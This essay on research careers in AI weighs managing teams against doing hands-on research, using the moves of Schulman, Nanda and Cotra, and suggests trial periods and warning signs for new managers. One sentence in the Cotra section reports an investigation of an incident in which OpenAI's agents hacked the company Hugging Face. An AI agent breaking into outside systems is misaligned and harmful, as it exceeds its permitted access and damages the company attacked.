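Schulman co-founded OpenAI and stayed for almost nine years. He helped lead post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, and then became head of alignment science, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic. CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To 'Gain New Perspectives'* quotes his announcement on X, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment and "return to hands-on technical work".

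Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI three months earlier, complaining that his safety team lacked computing power. Schulman wrote that he was not leaving "due to lack of support for alignment research", that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it, and that his decision was personal. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, although Leike was describing one team's computing power and Schulman the leadership's general attitude. A departing co-founder has reasons to be polite, so Schulman's denial is weak evidence about OpenAI. His stated wish to do technical work is easier to believe, because he could have left politely without mentioning it.

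Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about five months. In February 2025, Goldman reported that his reason for leaving was unclear and that he had not answered an emailed request for comment (*OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup after brief stint*, 2025). He became chief scientist of the company now called Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was then setting up.

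We therefore can't tell whether the hands-on work went better than leading had. He may have disliked it, or enjoyed it and received a more attractive offer. Even his job at Anthropic is unclear, since the company did not reply when CRN asked what it would be. He may not have returned to management afterwards, because a chief scientist can run a large department or mostly do research. *lessons from john schulman*, an online compilation, cites a research essay he wrote at Thinking Machines in 2025 as a sign that he still does technical work.

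The moves do not seem to have harmed Schulman's standing. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel included him in a panel of "some of the most insightful AI researchers I know" (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). But Schulman co-invented proximal policy optimization, a widely used method for training AI models, so his reputation never depended on having a team. Someone known mainly for running a group well might lose more by giving up that role.

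In a December 2025 interview with Cursor, which makes a coding tool, Schulman also said he had seen research managers succeed with two opposite styles. Some write a lot of code themselves, read all of their reports' code and give detailed technical feedback. Others stay out of the technical work and act as a sounding board. The hands-on style suits junior staff and projects with a clear goal, while the hands-off style suits experienced researchers who are exploring. This account comes from TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a machine-written summary that names the wrong interviewer, so its wording is less reliable than its gist.

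If he is right, a researcher who wants to keep writing code could do so while managing a small, junior team. With eight direct reports, reading everyone's code would take too long.

### Taking over a team

Nanda joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an individual contributor. A few months later the lead of its interpretability team unexpectedly stepped down, and Nanda gradually took over. He told 80,000 Hours that he had not known whether he would be good at the job but thinks it has gone "reasonably well". At the time of the interview he was 26, had about four years' experience in interpretability and led a team of about eight. MATS's *Neel Nanda* lists him as a senior research scientist, a title that does not show that he leads a team.

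He concludes that people should accept opportunities that scare them, so long as little can go wrong. Whether a management post meets that condition depends partly on the employer. A new manager risks much less if they can return to research after a bad year, and the team risks much less if someone is ready to replace them.

Nanda finds managing and supervising "really fun", and suspects that many researchers do it only grudgingly. He believes he has far more impact by improving the work of 10 to 20 other people than he could have alone. This is a self-assessment, though he attributes most of his career to luck. He considers managing a very different skill from research, and warns that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst because they have no time for their students.

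He got a lot of practice outside his own team by mentoring about 50 junior researchers over four years, many of them through MATS. He takes on eight people roughly every six months, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. That is six hours in total, or 45 minutes per person, compared with the four hours per report assumed in the break-even test. He often doesn't read their code, and just hopes "it's not full of bugs". He helps them with priorities and research taste, which takes him little time and would take them years to develop.

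This hands-off style works partly because Nanda selects people who can already do fairly well on their own. Mentoring also leaves out much of a people manager's job, so 45 minutes a week would be too little for most direct reports. Nanda admitted that he is bad at getting people to move on and had about 16 scholars at the time, which would take 12 hours a week at the same rate.

Nanda still does some research. According to MATS, he has grown more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious attempts to understand models fully, and now does less basic research and more work on practical safety problems such as monitoring. He has also passed some of the leadership to Arthur Conmy, whom he once mentored and who runs a newer team that develops interpretability tools for DeepMind's products. Nanda's manager, Rohin Shah, has made DeepMind safer largely by becoming an adviser whom decision makers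 trust, but Nanda warns that this kind of influence involves "a lot of time spent not doing research".

### Giving up a team

Cotra began as a researcher, led a team for about a year and then returned to research. In 2016 she joined the philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, where she spent more than six years mostly writing long reports about AI. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its foundation left hundreds of people without grants it had promised them, and Cotra made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks. In late 2023 she took charge of the funder's grants for technical AI safety, after everyone who had worked on them had left.

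She wanted to understand in depth why each line of research might help, whereas the funder had often relied on signs that an applicant was capable and cared about safety. One result was a detailed call for better tests of AI agents, which led to $25 million in grants. She told 80,000 Hours that she was pretty happy with it, though a critic could say the same effort would have funded twice as much work across ten areas.

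Leading the team went less well. Cotra said she was "not very good at hiring and management". Her plan was still vague, so she had to find people who understood it immediately. She was also a perfectionist, and editing other people's writing often took her longer than writing the text herself. She suspects she might have got through the grants for agent tests faster alone.

In September 2024 Ajeya Cotra began a four-month sabbatical. She considered becoming an independent writer, but came back to advise the funder's new director for catastrophic risks, Emily Oehlsen, this time without a team. She noticed that she was working more than before the break but that it felt easier. She later joined METR after a work trial there. By September 2026 she was studying how people could lose control of advanced AI, and had co-written an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the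 AI company Hugging Face (Patel (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra*).

Cotra's own manager changed at the same times as her role, so her experience doesn't establish that she was simply unsuited to management. Holden Karnofsky, who used to argue with her about the substance of her work, left the funder around the time she took over the grants. The remaining leaders had less time and knew less about AI. They let her try her approach, but she felt alone with it. When things improved under Oehlsen, she no longer had a team, but she also had an attentive manager again. Cotra now thinks that the person one reports to "matters a huge amount", and that she had underrated such everyday conditions.

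Cotra also missed working in depth. She likes to follow an argument through every objection, which is hard to do while making many grants quickly, whoever is in charge. A research manager in a similar position would need to work out whether the trouble comes from the people they manage, their boss or the subject, because giving up the team solves only the first of these problems. Cotra was managing grantmakers, and might have found it easier to direct people doing the research that interested her.

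### Trying the new role first

The three cases suggest some practical steps, but most of the details below are inference.

| Step | What happened in the cases | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Trial period | Cotra tried out work at METR before joining | Using a trial for a management post, with a review date |
| A few reports first | Nanda mentored junior researchers in small groups | Starting with two reports on an existing project |
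| Protected research time | Nanda kept doing research while leading a team | Reserving a fixed day each week |
| Agreed way back | Cotra returned to her employer without a team | Settling the terms before the change |

A trial needs to be long enough to test the difficult parts of the job. Nanda points out that researchers can tell within minutes or hours if their code works, and within days or weeks if an experiment was well designed, but it may take months to know whether a project was worth starting. After six weeks, a new manager will know whether they dread the weekly meetings but not whether they chose good projects for other people, so six months is a more sensible minimum.

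The manager and their boss should set the review date at the start, or the trial will probably become permanent without anyone deciding it should. They should also write down what the review will cover, such as which decisions the manager improved and whether the reports want to continue. Someone other than the two of them should ask the reports. Nanda advises people considering a job to speak privately to those who already work for the supervisor, and a lab can use the same method to check on a new manager.

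Cotra's difficulties are a reason to start a new manager with existing staff and a project whose aim is already clear, so that they don't have to hire people and set a direction at the same time. Two direct reports are enough to learn from. On the invented figures in the break-even test, a team of two takes six more hours of the manager's time each week than it gains, or 156 hours over six months. The employer can reduce that loss by having someone else do the hiring and planning during the trial, and should treat the remaining hours as time spent on training.

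Protected research time works only if the manager's boss agrees in advance which other duties will be moved to make room for it. If an interview can always displace the research day, the manager will have stopped getting that day within a month. A lead who is paired with a people manager can ask that person to take the interview. A manager should also avoid any experiment that the rest of the team is waiting for, because a crisis elsewhere would delay everyone. Replicating one of the team's surprising results is safer, and it keeps the manager familiar with the tools.

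### Signs that it isn't working

When a manager is struggling, their reports often wait for decisions. If three researchers each wait two days for an answer, the team has lost more than a week of work. The manager may have too many reports or may be keeping too many decisions to themselves. *what makes for good research managers mentors and leaders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that poor managers specify exactly what they want and how to do it without explaining why. Good managers explain the purpose, so the team can adapt when the plan runs into problems. A manager can test whether this helps by explaining the aim of each project and counting how many questions the team still asks. If the number barely falls, the team may be too large or too inexperienced for one person to manage.

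Redoing people's work is another warning sign, as Cotra found with her writers. Some rewriting is normal while a junior is learning, but it should decrease over a few months. If it doesn't, the manager may be changing things that are only matters of taste.

A research lead can also slowly lose the ability to judge results, and may be the last to notice. Nanda's example suggests a lead can stop reading code and still be useful, so the better test is whether they can still spot a weak result. On the invented evaluations team, a lead who had lost touch might have missed the formatting fault and announced the six-point difference. To check, a lead could read one set of raw results each month before seeing the team's interpretation, write down what they would test next, and compare their list with a strong contributor's. If the contributor keeps finding serious problems that the lead missed, the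 lead needs more research time or should hand over the scientific decisions.

The usual danger on the research track is unofficial management. A respected researcher turns down direct reports, but colleagues still ask them which experiment to run, new hires come to them for training, and teams expect them to settle arguments. They may spend ten hours a week on this without being able to hire anyone, change a priority or influence a performance review. At promotion time, the employer may see only that they produced less research. Their calendar will show how much of this work they do. The employer can then make them a research lead with authority over research direction, or give the duties to a manager.

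Some people would miss the influence if they stopped managing. Cotra realised that she likes to be close to an organisation's central decisions, and that without a useful way to take part she will "meddle" anyway and feel sad. For her, advising a director worked better than running a programme. A researcher with the same temperament who is thinking of taking on a team mainly to be heard could ask for a formal advisory role first.

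### Going back

Cotra could return to her old employer without a team. Others have changed companies, though few researchers have so many employers eager to take them back. Schulman went to Anthropic for technical work. In July 2026 Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, stepped down because stress and workload had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically", and within days OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining it (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). She was to work on using AI to build better AI, but it is unclear whether that means managing fewer people.

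Anyone else should agree with their employer on terms for returning to research before accepting a management post. These should cover their rank and pay on the technical ladder, a research project with enough computing power, and who will take over the people they manage. The terms are much easier to settle at the start, when nobody has failed. Colleagues may still see a return as a demotion unless the employer presented the post as a trial from the beginning.

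Finding a successor is the hardest part of leaving a management role. DeepMind found one in a researcher who had joined only months earlier, but few labs can count on that. When Schulman left OpenAI, he wrote that post-training was "in good hands" and had many talented people. A manager who may want to leave can prepare by letting one report run part of the team's work, as Conmy does at DeepMind.

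Both tracks may also have changed by the time someone wants to return. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Schulman predicted on Patel's panel that AI could surpass the best human experts at all computer-based intellectual work in three to four years. He expected people to keep deciding what AI systems should aim for, even if AI did all the technical work. If he is right, a manager who goes back to research in 2029 may have few experiments left to run by hand and may spend most of the day choosing goals and judging results.
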